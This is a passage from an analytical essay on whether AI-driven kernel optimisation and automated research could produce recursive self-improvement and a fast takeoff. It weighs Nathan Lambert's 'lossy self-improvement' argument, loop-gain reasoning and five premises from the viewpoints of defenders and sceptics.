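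Kernel work also teaches an AI system little about data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and better exercises for training a finished model. AI could help improve data too, but it is hard to tell whether new exercises are good without training a model on them.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI models are improving at research, but more slowly and less evenly than at kernel optimisation. Researchers could measure this by giving each new model both kernel tasks and research problems that take weeks to check. If scores on both rose together for several model generations, kernel results would be a useful early sign of general research ability.

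### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) makes one of the best-known arguments that AI will help to improve itself without causing a fast takeoff. He defines recursive self-improvement as requiring models that can keep improving themselves, gains that get bigger each time, and a loop that runs without losing efficiency. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists him among those who use the term in its strictest sense. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

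Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without one spoiling another. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were excited about software that would choose model designs automatically, but he says it never changed his job.

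He also expects little benefit from very large numbers of agents. In *Lossy self-improvement* he argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day. Similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. His last reason is that people will still decide who gets a company's chips. He thinks they are unlikely to hand AI systems billions of dollars of compute for their own experiments, though he doesn't consider this a large source of friction.

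Kernel optimisation belongs to the first of two stages Lambert describes. In that stage, AI automates engineering, which raises chip utilisation and gives a fixed boost to the rate of experiments. In the second, AI moves from "writing kernels to deciding on architectures" and runs minor experiments itself. Lambert sees no obvious way to reach a third stage, in which AI would discover whole new approaches.

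The best reply to Lambert is that friction weakens a loop but doesn't necessarily stop it from accelerating. Suppose the loop gain would be 1.5 without friction. If friction removes 30% of it, the gain is 1.05 and progress still accelerates. If friction removes 40%, the gain is 0.9 and progress doesn't accelerate. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but he doesn't measure them, so we can't tell from his argument whether the gain will stay above 1.

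Defenders of a fast takeoff can also reply that several of his frictions come from people, whose work AI may take over. A better model could plan tasks for 400 agents itself. Research judgement is hard to check, but a model could train it more easily by predicting the results of experiments and then checking its predictions. The field went from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years, so another ten years of progress at that rate could bring AI systems that do research very well. If those systems saved more compute than they used, companies would have a strong reason to give them more compute.

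This reply is stronger against Lambert's limits on agents and chips than against his point about narrow research. Checking whether many changes work together in a leading model takes a large training run, which even a clever planner can't avoid entirely. Recent data are inconclusive. METR's twofold acceleration seems to count against a forecast of straight-line progress, but Lambert also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and warned that every S-shaped curve looks exponential at the start.

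### The five premises, rewritten

The original argument was that faster kernels make research cheaper, cheaper research leads to a better model, and that model produces larger gains, ending in a takeoff that nothing outside software slows down. Each premise now needs extra conditions, and a sceptic has to argue more than that one of them is unproven.

1. *AI systems speed up kernels that companies already use, measured against the code they replace.* A defender can't rely on speed-ups of 50 or 400 times over slow starting code. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain over Google's own experts is the right kind of evidence, but companies have published few figures like it. A sceptic can't dismiss that gain as a benchmark trick, and must instead show that the most heavily used kernels have little room left for improvement.

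2. *These kernels take up enough of a company's computing time to make its research much cheaper.* A defender needs to know the kernels' share of that time and how close the chips already are to their limits. A sceptic can use Amdahl's law to limit the direct gain, but must also argue that indirect gains, such as fairer tests of unfamiliar model designs, are small.

3. *The company spends what it saves on research, and this produces models that are better at AI research in general.* A defender needs evidence that skill carries over from tasks with a single score to choosing problems and combining ideas. Better benchmark results alone aren't enough. A sceptic who thinks AI will continue to lack research taste should say how to measure it, and explain why Claude's research decisions already compare well with those of people.

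4. *Each round of improvement, from kernels and everything else, adds more than the one before.* A defender needs a loop gain above 1. Kernels can't sustain this alone, so most of the later gains must come from algorithms and data. A defender could do without this premise if full automation gave research a large enough jump at the start. A sceptic can point out that most current estimates of the loop gain, including Naam's, are below 1. But those estimates describe the loop today, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The sceptic must therefore argue that the loop gain will level off below 1, and that full automation would not bring a large enough jump.

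5. *Experiments, chips, training time and politics leave room for enough rounds within about a year.* A defender must explain how AI could learn what it needs from small experiments or get many more chips, and how a round that now takes about a year could shrink to weeks. A sceptic needs a severe bottleneck, because a moderate one could still let research run 30 times as fast. Political resistance might provide one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that $85 billion worth of projects had been cancelled over three years. That is still small next to the $1.3 trillion a year that Goldman Sachs expects the industry to invest.

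A defender could also drop the first two premises and start from AI systems that automate research by any route, as Forethought's models do. Faster kernels would then only be evidence of what AI can do, and the strength of that evidence would depend on whether the skill carries over to the rest of research. A sceptic could no longer rely on Amdahl's law or the hardware limits on kernels, because neither limits better algorithms.
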